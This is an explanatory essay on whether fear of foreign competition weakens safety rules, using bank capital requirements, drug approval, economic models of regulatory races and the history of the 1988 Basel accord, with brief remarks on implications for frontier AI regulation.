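# Does Fear of Foreign Competition Weaken Safety Rules? Evidence from Bank Capital and Drug Approval, and What It Predicts for Frontier AI

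## The question, and how bank and drug rules work

Regulatory competition occurs when governments compete through the rules they set for business. A government may loosen a rule to keep firms at home or attract them from abroad. It may also tighten a rule to attract customers or protect its own taxpayers and consumers. Scholars call it a race to the bottom when governments lower standards in turn, each afraid of losing business to the others, and a race to the top when they raise standards in turn.

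The claim that a country afraid of foreign rivals will relax its safety rules is now common in arguments about artificial intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the factors that worsen every AI risk, because a race pushes developers to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Governments face similar pressure when lobbyists warn that a strict rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would send business, talent or strategic advantage to another country. Frontier AI rules are only a few years old, too recent to show whether this pressure weakens them, but bank capital and drug approval rules have a longer record.

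The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American corporate law. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) recounts that a company could take its charter from any state and do business in all of them, so states relaxed their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and Delaware won. Scholars who looked for the same pattern between countries mostly failed to find it. Studies of environmental rules, for instance, found that strictness had little effect on where firms located. *Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016) surveyed labor, environmental, corporate and banking rules and concluded that a race happens only if firms move across borders in response to rules and governments set rules to influence those moves. It found that these two conditions rarely hold together.

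That does not refute the claim. Vogel and Kagan point out that governments may keep rules weaker than their citizens want because they fear losing competitiveness, even if the fear is unwarranted. Perceived competition, the belief among regulators, politicians or firms that stricter rules at home will benefit foreign rivals, can therefore weaken rules whether or not anyone can measure the rivalry. In *The political economy of post-crisis regulatory response*, a study of banking, Walter (2014) judged the harm from strict national rules to be "more intuitively understood than comprehensively demonstrated". Even comparing how strict two countries' rules are is difficult. Walter reproduces official American figures that put Goldman Sachs's capital at the end of 2013 at 7.71 percent of its assets under American accounting rules, but 4.09 percent under the international rules that European banks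 use.

Bank capital and drug approval are good tests because both have decades of international competition and documented harms. Bank supervisors have bargained over a common capital minimum since the 1980s, and 489 American banks failed between 2008 and 2013. Drug companies have long submitted the same medicines to many national regulators, and the sedative thalidomide, sold in dozens of countries around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The two kinds of rule also differ in whom they bind, so comparing them can show whether that matters.

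### Bank capital

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 8 from its owners and 92 that it borrowed, mostly from depositors. If some of its borrowers default, the owners' 8 absorbs the losses first.

| | At the start | After a loss of 5 | After a loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 100 | 95 | 90 |
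| Owed to depositors and other lenders | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Capital | 8 | 3 | −2 |

The bank's debts do not shrink when its borrowers fail to pay. After a loss of 5, the owners have lost more than half their stake, and nobody else has lost anything. After a loss of 10, the owners have nothing left and the bank is insolvent, because it owes 2 more than it owns.

Bank capital is a source of funds, and the bank has already lent the money out. Farag, Harland and Nixon, in the Bank of England primer *Bank capital and liquidity*, warn against thinking of capital as cash that banks "hold" in a vault, as people's usual way of talking suggests. A bank that must raise its capital from 8 to 10 has to replace 2 of the borrowed money behind its loans with its owners' money, or else lend less.

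Banks resist capital requirements because having less capital raises their owners' percentage return when the bank makes a profit. If the bank in the table earns a profit of 1, its owners make 12.5 percent on the 8 they put in. If they had put in only 4, they would make a little under 25 percent, because the bank would have to pay interest on the extra 4 it borrowed. Their losses would be magnified just as much, but other people would bear part of them.

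Someone has to cover the missing 2. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation repays insured depositors up to a limit, and in 2008 the government added emergency support. Damage also spreads from bank to bank. Farag and colleagues explain that depositors may suspect other banks of having made similar loans or of having lent to the bank that failed. *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a Congressional Research Service primer for the US Congress, explains why banks left to themselves would probably use too little capital. Insured depositors have little reason to check how safe their bank is, and banks don't take into account the harm their own failure would do to the rest of the system.

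Regulators therefore set a capital requirement, the minimum capital a bank must have, usually as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets by multiplying the value of each asset by a percentage that reflects how risky regulators consider it, then adding up the results. American rules give US government bonds a weight of 0 percent, most first mortgages on homes 50 percent, and most loans to companies 100 percent. If the requirement is 8 percent, a bank with $100 of company loans needs $8 of capital, while a bank with $100 of home mortgages has risk-weighted assets of $50 and needs $4.

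The weights can be wrong. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bought highly rated mortgage-backed securities, partly because these paid more than other assets with the same weight, and then lost far more on them than the weights implied. Regulators therefore now also use a leverage ratio, which compares capital with all assets regardless of risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* defends it as protection against errors in the weights.

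Most countries take their bank capital requirements from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that agrees on minimum standards (Basel I, II and III). The standards are not legally binding until a country writes them into its own law.

### Drug approval

A regulator must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*, a company first tests a drug's basic safety in the laboratory and in animals. It then runs trials in people, usually small ones to find a tolerable dose and then larger ones to learn whether the drug works. Next, the company submits its data. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, according to the Hemophilia Federation of America's *What is a Drug, as Defined by the FDA?* Its reviewers then study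 the evidence on safety and effectiveness, and its inspectors visit the factory. The agency either approves the drug or sends a letter listing the application's deficiencies. A company that receives such a letter can answer the questions, run more studies, appeal or give up.

The FDA approves a drug when it judges the evidence good enough to stop waiting for more. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, from a University of Florida training program, explains that the agency keeps monitoring drugs after they reach the market because complete safety information is impossible at the time of approval. Friends of Cancer Research's *Drug Approval Process* puts the average time from laboratory discovery to approval at 8.5 years. Companies pay the agency user fees, which help fund its reviews.

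### Whom a rule binds

Most bank capital rules are home-firm rules, which a country applies to its own banks wherever they do business. Drug approval is a market-access rule, which applies to every drug sold in a territory, wherever its maker is based.

A home-firm rule exposes a strict country's banks to undercutting. Suppose owners expect a return of 10 percent on capital and lenders expect 4 percent. A foreign bank that must fund 8 of every 100 it lends with capital pays 0.80 to its owners and 3.68 to its lenders, for a total of 4.48. A domestic bank under a 16 percent requirement pays 1.60 and 3.36, for a total of 4.96. The foreign bank can therefore offer the same loan at a rate almost half a percentage point lower.

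Economists dispute how large this gap really is. A bank with twice the capital is safer, so its owners should accept a lower return. If they accepted 7 percent instead of 10, the strict bank's costs would also come to 4.48, closing the gap. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, side with those who think capital is expensive, citing the tax advantages of debt and the difficulty outside investors have in judging a bank's health.

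Their study gives the best measure of the undercutting. Between 1998 and 2007, the British regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it regulated, ranging from 8 to 23 percent. Foreign banks could operate in Britain through a subsidiary, a separate company subject to British capital rules, or through a branch, which followed its home country's rules, typically a flat 8 percent. Branches made up 173 of the 277 banks in the sample. When the regulator tightened requirements, the banks under its rules cut their lending. The branches lent more, which offset about a third of that cut, so most of the tightening's effect remained.

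An American drug company cannot avoid FDA rules on its American sales in this way by moving to Basel, because a drug that Swiss regulators have approved is still illegal to sell in the United States until the FDA approves it too. In *Exporting Standards*, a study of how European Union rules spread abroad, Bradford (2014) argues more generally that capital can leave a strict jurisdiction but consumers stay where they are, so a firm that wants to sell to them has to meet their government's standards. Vogel and Kagan add that exporters who have already adapted to a strict market often press for the same rules at home.

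Drug regulators still compete on speed, prestige, fees and the location of trials. Patients and politicians notice a drug lag, which is how much later a medicine reaches patients in one country than in another. Approving an important treatment first brings prestige, and fees matter where companies can choose which agency reviews an application. Trials bring money and early treatment to hospitals. Because a company can test its drug in one country and submit the results in another, rules on how to run a trial are more exposed to foreign competition than the final decision on sale.

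### What counts as a weaker rule

Erosion means weakening a safety rule by lowering its level, delaying it, narrowing its scope or softening its enforcement.

A change in the level is usually the easiest to see. A regulator can cut the capital ratio itself or, less visibly, keep the ratio and cut the weights. If the weight on home mortgages falls from 50 to 25 percent, the bank with 100 of mortgages needs 2 of capital instead of 4, even though the headline ratio is still 8 percent. For drugs, the level falls when a regulator accepts a smaller trial, or a laboratory measurement in place of evidence that patients live longer.

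Postponing a rule's deadline delays its effect without changing its text, as when banks win extra years to comply or a drug company is allowed to finish its trial after sales begin.

Narrowing a rule's scope exempts some firms or products. In 2012 American regulators proposed that all banks subtract from their capital any unrealized losses on bonds they might sell. Banks objected that their capital would swing too much, and the final rule of 2013 covered only the largest and most international banks. It did not cover Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. The exemption probably did not cause the failure, because most of the bank's bonds were in an accounting category to which the rule did not apply.

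Soft enforcement is the hardest form to detect. If the bank in the table does not record its loss of 5, it still reports capital of 8. According to Walter, Indonesian banks did this on a large scale after the Asian crisis of 1997 and 1998. They reported capital ratios of around 20 percent, compared with about 12 percent for American banks, while under-reporting their bad loans.

None of the four forms includes rules that a government wanted but never proposed because it feared foreign competition, so a count of weakened rules tends to understate the influence of that fear. Vogel and Kagan concede that it is hard to say how strict rules would have been in a less integrated world.

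Eroding a safety rule is also not always harmful. A medicine might prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the drug is sound, an extra year of review means 1,000 more people die. The delay is worth it only if the chance of finding a hidden danger, multiplied by the deaths that danger would have caused, is roughly 1,000 or more. A one-in-ten chance of catching a fault that would kill 5,000 people comes to only 500. Bank rules can be too strict as well. A bank with no borrowed money could never fail, as the Congressional Research Service observes, but very high capital requirements may reduce lending and push it toward firms outside bank regulation. Basel I, the 1988 standard, required the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for one to a shaky company, which gave banks a reason to shed the safer loans. Lowering the requirement for safer loans weakened the rule, but the change was defensible.

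### Other reasons a rule might weaken

If a government fears competition from foreign banks and then relaxes its capital rules, the fear may have played no part in the decision. Four other explanations need checking.

Domestic lobbying is the explanation most likely to be mistaken for foreign competition, because firms dislike costly rules whether or not they have foreign rivals, and they can argue more persuasively from the national interest than from profit. In 2010 the chairman of the British Bankers' Association warned against national additions that would disturb the level playing field, meaning equally strict rules for competing firms in different countries. Yet Walter also reports that the finance chief of JP Morgan, which then had the highest capital requirement of any American bank, suggested publicly that the bank's size gave it enough pricing power to offset the disadvantage. It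 helps to check who got relief, because foreign competition is a poor explanation if purely local banks gained as much as international ones.

Rules can also loosen because people forget past disasters. New capital rules tend to follow financial crises, and Walter notes that political coalitions against banks are often stronger after costly crises. Capital is seriously tested only in a downturn, so after ten quiet years it is hard to tell whether a rule prevented failures or was never needed. If rules loosen as the years since the last crisis pass, with no change abroad to prompt it, that suggests forgetting is the cause.

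A change of government can be enough to weaken the rules, even without fear of foreign competition. American law lets bank regulators set capital at whatever level they deem "necessary and appropriate", so new appointees can change requirements substantially without a vote in Congress. The timing of a change therefore helps identify its cause, especially when complaints about foreign rivals were just as loud under the previous appointees and had no effect.

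Finally, regulators sometimes change a rule because it was flawed. Such corrections are hard to distinguish from changes driven by worry about foreign competition, because one document can address both concerns. *The FPC's assessment of bank capital requirements*, a reappraisal by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, contains both a review of the research literature and an annex on comparing British requirements with those of other jurisdictions. Published evidence that the old rule worked badly suggests a correction. So does a finding that some requirements are too lax and others too strict, which is what a regulator looking for errors should expect. A regulator worried about foreign competition will loosen rules mainly where other countries' rules are looser.

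## What economic models say about regulators who compete

Economists began writing formal models of competition between bank regulators around 2001. The early models all predicted a race to the bottom, but in later ones standards rise under some conditions. The models differ more in whose losses the government counts than in how banks respond to rules. Nearly all concern rules that a government applies to its own country's firms.

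### How much strictness costs

If owners expect 10 percent and lenders 4 percent, as before, a bank under an 8 percent capital requirement pays 4.48 a year to fund a loan of 100. Under a 10 percent requirement it pays 1.00 to its owners and 3.60 to its lenders, or 4.60. The stricter country's banks therefore pay 0.12 percentage points more. That is $1,200 a year on a $1 million company loan, which might be enough to make the company switch banks, and $12 a year on a $10,000 car loan.

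The true gap in funding costs is smaller if safer banks can borrow at lower rates. A bank with 10 of capital can lose a quarter more than a bank with 8 before its lenders lose anything. If the safer bank's lenders accept 3.9 percent instead of 4, its funding cost drops to 4.51 and the gap shrinks by three-quarters. At about 3.87 percent, the gap disappears.

Insured depositors weaken this argument somewhat, because they have no reason to accept less interest from a safer bank. Haufler and Maier (2019), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards*, build a model that includes this effect. In an earlier draft, they use it to answer the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, who argue that more capital need not raise a bank's overall costs. A bank that funds itself with more capital gives up part of an implicit subsidy from taxpayers, so its own costs do rise. But taxpayers were already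 bearing that part of the increase, so moving it to the bank does not make the country as a whole poorer.

Real changes in requirements are often about this size. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system by 1 percentage point, to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. At the prices in the example, that saves a bank 0.06 percentage points on a company loan. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in May 2025, the speaker concluded that international capital standards do not unduly constrain lending, but urged caution about the evidence. Small cost gaps can still matter to governments if they expect a lot of business to move.

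### A game between two countries

In a simple model, two countries each choose strict or lax capital rules. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each one covers everything a government might care about, including bank profits, jobs and the cost of bank failures.

| | Both strict | Both lax | Undercutting a strict rival | Being undercut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lax country wins business and escapes the failures | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Both go lax |
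| The lax country's taxpayers bear the failures | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | Both stay strict |
| Undercutting doesn't pay, but being undercut still hurts | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Depends on what each expects |

In the top row, a country whose rival is strict gets 4 by going lax and 3 by staying strict. If the rival is lax, the country gets 2 by going lax and 1 by staying strict. Going lax is better either way, so both countries do it and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both staying strict.

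The middle row changes only the payoffs for cases in which business moves. The undercutting country still wins customers, but its own taxpayers pay when the extra loans go bad, so it gets 2.5 instead of 4. The strict country still loses customers, but it no longer bears the risk of their loans, so it gets 2.2 instead of 1. Staying strict now gives a higher payoff whether the rival stays strict (3 against 2.5) or loosens its rules (2.2 against 2).

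In the bottom row, neither country gains by undercutting a strict rival, but each does best by going lax if it expects the other to. With these numbers, a government does better by loosening its rules if it puts the chance of a lax rival above one in three. Perceived competition can therefore weaken rules in both countries, even though each would stay strict if it trusted the other to do the same.

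### Why regulators may set standards too low

*Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) presents the standard model of a race to the bottom. *The Cross-border Effects of Bank Capital Regulation* (Bahaj and Malherbe, 2021) describes the model's main mechanism. Two countries each have a bank that lends in both but follows only its home regulator's capital requirement. When one regulator lowers its requirement, its bank's costs fall, and the bank takes customers from its competitor in both markets.

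Each regulator wants a stable banking system and profitable banks. Dell'Ariccia (2016), in *Governance and Policy Challenges of Forming and Running a Supervisory and Regulatory Union*, says regulators may care about profits because the industry has captured them, or because they care about everyone in their country with a stake in the banks.

When a regulator in this model tightens the rules, foreign banks become less likely to suffer from a failure across the border, and they gain customers. The regulator ignores both benefits because they go to foreigners, but counts the profits that its own bank loses. These benefits are externalities, meaning effects on outsiders, and ignoring them leads each regulator to set standards too low.

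A common regulator would count the effects on both countries and set a higher standard. But it would probably have to apply the same standard everywhere, which is a disadvantage for countries whose banking systems differ. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez therefore expect common regulators to emerge mainly among similar countries. Dell'Ariccia adds that close financial links make a common regulator more attractive, because each country's rules then affect the others more, and notes that the euro area's banking union fits this pattern.

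Dell'Ariccia and Marquez also find that all the countries will prefer a common regulator only if its standard is higher than the strictest national one. Suppose one country requires 10 percent capital, the other requires 8, and the proposed common standard is 9. The 8 percent country would refuse, because it would have to accept a stricter rule than it wanted while its competitor relaxed from 10 to 9, becoming less safe and more competitive. It would get something in return only if the common standard were above 10, so that its competitor had to tighten too.

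Agreements that leave some countries out are harder to form. Banks inside such a union lose business to banks outside it, which makes joining less attractive to a country with strong links to outsiders. Outsiders also have less to gain from joining, because the union has already made its members stricter.

Sinn (2003), in *Risktaking, Limited Liability, and the Competition of Bank Regulators*, reached a similarly gloomy conclusion by a different route. In this model there is no deposit insurance, so the people who lend to a bank bear the loss when it fails. A government maximizes

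*W* = *αU* + *βΠ*

where *U* is what lenders to the country's banks expect to receive, *Π* is the banks' expected profit, *α* is the share of those lenders who live in the country, and *β* is the share of the banks' owners who do. A stricter capital requirement takes money from owners and gives it to lenders, and it also makes banks choose safer investments. If all the owners are at home and all the lenders are abroad, the government imposes no requirement at all. If lenders are at least as domestic as owners, it requires enough capital for banks to repay their lenders in full even when their investments fail.

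Sinn thought rules would usually be too lax because banks tend to borrow from around the world while their owners are domestic. Foreigners owned about 3 percent of the equity of German financial institutions but held 17 percent of German banks' bonds and other liabilities. Sinn had no comparable figures for other countries, so it is unclear how typical Germany was. The result also depends on lenders being unable to tell strictly regulated banks from laxly regulated ones. If they could, they would charge strictly regulated banks less, which would offset part of the cost of strict rules.

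### When governments go stricter than they need to

Haufler and Maier try to explain why several countries set capital requirements above the international minimum after the 2008 financial crisis, which should not happen if governments are racing to the bottom. Their model has two identical countries. Within each, banks differ in quality, meaning how likely the projects they finance are to succeed. The government insures deposits, so taxpayers pay when a bank fails. Borrowers cannot judge an individual bank's quality, but they know the average quality of each country's banks.

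A capital requirement drives out weak banks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a weak bank lends 100 to firms that will repay 130 if their projects succeed, which happens a quarter of the time, and nothing if they fail. Depositors want only their money back, and owners want a 10 percent return.

- With an 8 percent requirement, the bank keeps 38 after repaying 92 to its depositors, but only a quarter of the time. Its owners expect 9.5 and want 8.8, so the bank opens. Taxpayers can expect to pay 69.
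- With a 10 percent requirement, the bank keeps 40 a quarter of the time. Its owners expect 10 and want 11, so the bank closes.

The bad bank survives under the laxer rule only because taxpayers repay its depositors three times out of four. Better banks can afford the stricter rule, although it raises their costs too. Once the worst banks have gone, borrowers know the remaining banks are more reliable, so they will pay more for their loans. Haufler and Maier call this the selection effect. They show that introducing a small capital requirement where there was none can even raise the total profits of the country's banks.

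That gain runs out as the requirement rises, because fewer bad banks are left to remove. Once each government has reached the level it considers best, further tightening sends lending abroad, as in the race-to-the-bottom models. This affects foreign taxpayers as well as foreign banks, because the taxpayers now insure more loans, some of them from weak banks that the extra business has drawn into the market. Consumers in both countries also lose, because firms borrow and produce less overall.

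Let *α*, *β* and *γ* now stand for the weights that a government puts on bank profits, taxpayers and consumers. The net effect of one country's tightening on the other has the same sign as

*αφ* − *γ*(*φ* + *s*) − *βt*

where *φ* represents the gain to foreign banks, *s* the additional loss to foreign consumers that comes from the selection effect, and *t* the extra burden on foreign taxpayers. If a government cares only about its banks, *β* and *γ* are zero and the result is positive. Strictness then helps the neighbor, and governments provide too little of it, as Dell'Ariccia and Marquez found. If a government weighs all three groups equally, the two *φ* terms cancel and the result is negative. Strictness then pushes costs onto the neighbor, and governments provide too much of it. This is a race to the top, though standards end up higher than the two countries would choose together.

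How plausible this is depends heavily on who pays for failures. Haufler and Maier assume that the losses from a failed bank stay in its home country, but in 2008 they often spread to other countries. If failures spread across borders, a strict country protects its neighbors as well as itself, which brings back one of the reasons for standards to be too low.

The weights matter just as much, and there is some evidence about them. *The political economy of financial regulation*, a study of regulators' positions on proposed international rules, found that a regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a rule if its country's leading bank did. Smaller banks had no such influence, even where together they had a larger share of the domestic market than the leading bank. The effect came from regulators who had previously worked at large banks. These findings seem to fit Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's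 model better than one in which governments weigh everyone equally, although a regulator may side with its largest bank without considering foreign competition.

Haufler and Maier also note that Swiss banks' share of European bank credit rose from under 4 percent in 2008 to 6.5 percent in 2015, despite unusually strict Swiss rules. This is weak evidence that strictness is harmless, because the Swiss franc rose by more than a third against the euro in those years, which by itself would make Swiss loans look larger.

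### Why a common standard can backfire

If competition lowers standards, countries could respond by agreeing on a common one. In Viral Acharya's 2003 model, regulators choose both how much capital to require and what to do with insolvent banks. According to Bahaj and Malherbe, Acharya found that discretion over failing banks can undermine the benefits of coordinating capital rules.

Suppose two countries agree on an 8 percent capital requirement. One closes failing banks promptly, and the other usually rescues them. Bank owners in the lenient country have less to fear from failure, so their banks take bigger risks and earn more in good years, which lets them take business from banks in the strict country. The strict country's regulator then comes under pressure to be lenient too. A lenient country ought to have a higher capital requirement to offset the risks that its rescues encourage, but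 the common standard rules that out. Both countries can end up with more generous rescues than before under the same capital requirement.

Day-to-day supervision poses a similar problem, because one government can't easily observe how closely another checks its banks. Buck and Schliephake (2013), in *The regulator's trade-off*, treat supervision and capital requirements as two tools that a regulator can combine. In their model, when foreigners cannot observe supervision, countries race to the bottom in capital requirements, and an international standard then makes them better off. So whether a common standard helps depends partly on what governments can still change after signing it.

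### When regulators ask for an agreement

These models treat a government as a single decision-maker. In *Capital Rules* (2004), the political scientist David Singer instead studied regulators who answer to a legislature, and asked why some press for international standards while others resist them.

In Singer's account, legislators will step in if the financial system looks unsafe or if the domestic industry is losing ground. A regulator who faces neither problem can leave the rules alone. If confidence in the system's stability is falling, the regulator can calm legislators by tightening the rules. But if less regulated foreign firms are also gaining business, tightening makes the domestic industry's position worse. An international agreement can address both problems because it makes foreign firms tighten too. The theory therefore predicts that regulators will seek agreements when they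 face both pressures, and resist them when they have nothing to gain from constraining foreign firms. Singer developed the theory partly to explain the 1988 Basel accord, so the accord is weaker evidence for it than a later case that fit would be.

Regulators who want an agreement may not get one. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that the outcome depends on whether other countries have a reason to copy the dominant financial centers, which Simmons took to be the United States and the United Kingdom, and on whether those centers are harmed if other countries don't copy them. Where other countries prefer to stay lax and this harms the dominant centers, market forces won't lead those countries to tighten their rules, so political pressure is needed.

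### Predictions for the cases

A regulator gains from undercutting another only if business can move in response. Capital rules should therefore weaken more readily than drug approval decisions. Drug rules should weaken mainly for clinical trials or where companies can choose their regulator. If approval standards have fallen just as far as capital rules under foreign pressure, the mobility of business does not explain the weakening.

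The two main models make opposite predictions about how willing countries with very large international banks will be to go above the common minimum. Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's reasoning suggests these countries should be especially reluctant, because their banks have the most foreign business to lose. Haufler and Maier's suggests they should be especially willing, because their taxpayers have the most to lose from a failure, and that they should be more willing still if a recent bailout has reminded everyone of the cost.

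An international minimum should change how governments weaken their rules. Those that can no longer cut the headline requirement have reason to loosen what foreigners see less clearly, such as risk weights, supervision and the treatment of failing banks. If every country joined willingly, the minimum should be high. A minimum below the strictest national standard suggests that at least one country was pressured into joining.

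Expectations about rivals should matter separately from actual losses of business. If governments loosen their rules after a rival merely announces a delay, but keep them strict when they trust the rival to do the same, they are behaving like the countries in the bottom row of the table. A government that loosens while its rivals remain strict either believes it gains by undercutting them or has domestic reasons for loosening.

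## The first Basel accord, 1983 to 1988

The first common standard for bank capital grew out of a bailout. In 1982 Mexico, and soon other Latin American countries, could no longer repay their foreign loans. Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* reports that the nine largest American banks had lent Mexico, Argentina and Brazil sums equal to 140 percent of the banks' combined capital. Losing a little over 70 percent of that money would have wiped out that capital.

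The US government wanted the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments in difficulty, to give the debtors enough new credit to keep paying the banks. Congress had to approve an American contribution of $8.4 billion at a time of high unemployment, and the chairman of the House Banking Committee doubted the appeal of "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers". *Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes the bargain that followed, in which Congress would approve the money in return for stricter regulation of the banks.

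### Congress attaches a condition

American banks objected that Japanese banks, their toughest rivals, operated with less capital, and that stricter rules at home would widen the gap. Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning. The regulators at first offered Congress a plan with no formal capital standard, and the banks rejected even that. The banks then successfully challenged the regulators' legal power to set capital levels. Blom thinks this victory backfired by pushing Congress toward a strict law.

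The International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 called for capital standards for all American banks and directed the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement on them. Amrein (2024), in *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*, traces the second instruction to Congress's fear of putting American banks at a disadvantage. Congress still demanded more capital, but because of this fear it tied the American rule to what other countries would do.

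In 1984 Volcker proposed to the central bank governors who met in Basel that banks everywhere have capital of at least 5 percent of their assets, but the governors refused. An insider recalled that the Basel Committee greeted his plans for a common standard "with a yawn."

In January 1986 American regulators proposed a new capital rule on their own. It would have weighted banks' assets by risk and required banks to hold capital against promises that do not appear on their balance sheets, such as standby letters of credit, under which a bank pays a customer's debt if the customer does not. The existing rule, which TIME put at 6 percent of total assets, did neither. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Quarterly Review* (1988) reports that standby letters of credit at the ten largest American banks grew from 7.6 percent of assets in 1981 to 11.6 percent in mid-1985.

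Most of the banks that commented supported the idea in principle. But many objected that foreign banks without such a rule could underprice them, even inside the United States. That autumn the regulators put the proposal aside and began talks with the Bank of England.

### The US-UK proposal of January 1987

The Bank of England had three reasons of its own to want a deal, according to Tamura (2005) in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*. The Bank was reforming British finance and wanted a way to treat the new off-balance-sheet business, it disliked the capital standard that the European Community was developing, and British banks, too, were under pressure from thinly capitalized Japanese banks.

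The two sides already weighted assets in similar ways, but they disagreed about what counted as capital. The Americans accepted certain bonds that convert into shares and the British accepted some kinds of preferred stock, but neither accepted the other's. They solved this by dividing capital into two tiers. The first tier held funds that both countries agreed could absorb losses immediately, and it counted without limit. The second tier held the disputed items and counted only up to the amount of the first.

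When the two countries announced the proposal in January 1987, Volcker called it a "breakthrough", but it did not yet bind any bank. The American agencies deferred final action until more countries joined (Lichtenstein 1988, *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*). Seven of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, and an agreement without Japan would not have addressed the American banks' main complaint.

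The proposal did, however, let its sponsors threaten that banks from countries outside the agreement could lose access to London and New York, the two most important financial centers. American authorities postponed decisions on licenses for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the US market, and American and British officials made statements that also suggested banks could be excluded. Tamura found that Japanese bankers took the threat seriously and thought exclusion would be disastrous for their international business.

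The United States and Britain threatened to close their markets, which made a home-firm rule work more like drug approval. A Japanese bank that kept its capital low risked losing its customers in London and New York. Few other countries could have made such a threat.

Other members of the Basel Committee now had reason to hurry, since they could influence the standard only by helping to write it. In April 1987 the committee decided to work from the US-UK text. Smaller members resented this. Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, warned that the approach could make countries less willing to cooperate in the long run.

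### What Japan and others obtained

Japanese banks owned many company shares, which they recorded at the price they had paid. By the mid-1980s many of these shares were worth far more, and banks sold some when they needed to cover losses. Japanese guidelines therefore let banks count as capital 70 percent of the unrealized gain, the difference between the market price and the recorded price. American and British officials wanted to count none of it, because share prices are volatile.

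In June 1987 a Federal Reserve delegation went to Japan to argue the point. The Japanese Ministry of Finance had calculated what the US-UK formula implied for each country's banks, and Japanese banks came out far behind American and British ones. The ministry then compared these results with credit ratings. Moody's, an American rating agency, gave its highest grade to nine major Japanese banks but to only one of the large American banks in the comparison, J.P. Morgan, and it rated BankAmerica below investment grade. The ministry argued that a formula so at odds with the market's judgment had to be wrong. This argument was weaker than it sounded, because the Japanese government's policy was to let no bank fail, so a high rating may have reflected the government's strength as much as the bank's. The Americans nevertheless gave way on the principle, and the two sides still had to agree on a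 percentage.

The Japanese banks' association announced in August that it no longer insisted on 70 percent, and in September the three countries settled on 45. Banks that sold their shares paid 50 to 60 percent tax on the gain, so 45 percent was roughly what they would have kept.

An invented example shows how much the concession was worth and why it was dangerous. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 10,000 and needs capital of 8 percent, or 800, at least half of it in the first tier. Its shareholders have put in 400. It also owns shares that cost 100 and are now worth 1,000, an unrealized gain of 900. Forty-five percent of that gain, or 405, is eligible for the second tier, which can count for up to 400, so the bank meets the standard without raising any money. If share prices halve, the gain shrinks to 400, of which only 180 counts. The bank's capital ratio falls to 5.8 percent even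 though every borrower is still paying.

The ministry's motives were mixed. Tamura argues that it wanted Japanese banks to have more capital but had failed to enforce its own guidelines, so it used the foreign negotiations to push for the increase at home. Its officials warned the banks privately that the final terms might be severe. Japanese banks raised about 10 trillion yen from shareholders between 1987 and 1989, although their assets grew about as fast as their capital. Blom, however, reports that the ministry saw no need for higher capital. Two domestic plans from 1987 support Tamura's account, one to apply risk weights to all of a bank's assets and the other to tighten a limit on foreign assets. But the ministry may have intended these plans partly to impress the other negotiators.

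Countries besides Japan also won concessions. French negotiators wanted capital to include the reserves that their banks had built up against bad loans. According to Prabhakar's *Varieties of Regulation* (2013), the Germans wanted a narrow definition of capital, and the Federal Reserve conceded major points to them. The first tier consisted mainly of shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves, and the second included most of the items that individual countries wanted. The Americans later got one kind of preferred stock added to the first tier.

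The committee also let each country decide how to treat banks' holdings of each other's shares. If two banks each issue new shares worth 100 and sell them to the other, both report 100 more capital, though no new money has come in. France and Britain already subtracted such holdings from capital. Japan decided to subtract them only where banks had deliberately arranged them to raise their capital ratios, and it applied that test leniently.

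### How the minimum came to be 8 percent

The Basel Committee published a draft for comment on December 10, 1987, and the central bank governors adopted the final accord in July 1988. Banks had until the end of 1992 to raise their capital to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, with at least 4 percent in Tier 1 capital. Peter Cooke, the committee's chairman, later said the 8 percent figure was set "by the seat of the pants".

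The 8 percent minimum was not quite arbitrary. Amrein reports that suggestions within the committee had aimed at 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. The committee's calculations showed that most banks were already between 7 and 10 percent, though French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion. Swiss banks could easily have met a higher minimum. In Dell'Ariccia and Marquez's model, a minimum that the best-capitalized banks can easily meet is a sign that some country joined unwillingly, which fits the evidence that Japan was under pressure.

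There were also doubts about how many failures the accord's required level of capital could prevent. Well before the deadline, critics pointed out that many American banks, including several major Texas banks, had failed or needed reorganizing although they had looked well capitalized. Caesar, in *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform*, replied that weak supervision was to blame. Both explanations are a problem for the accord, which fixed a ratio and left supervision to each country. The debt crisis also suggests that the protection was limited. Oatley puts the exposure of the most heavily committed American bank to five troubled Latin American debtors at 263 percent of its capital, so a loss of 38 percent on those loans would have ruined it. If the bank had held a third more capital, about the step from 6 to 8 percent, the ruinous loss would have risen only to about 51 percent.

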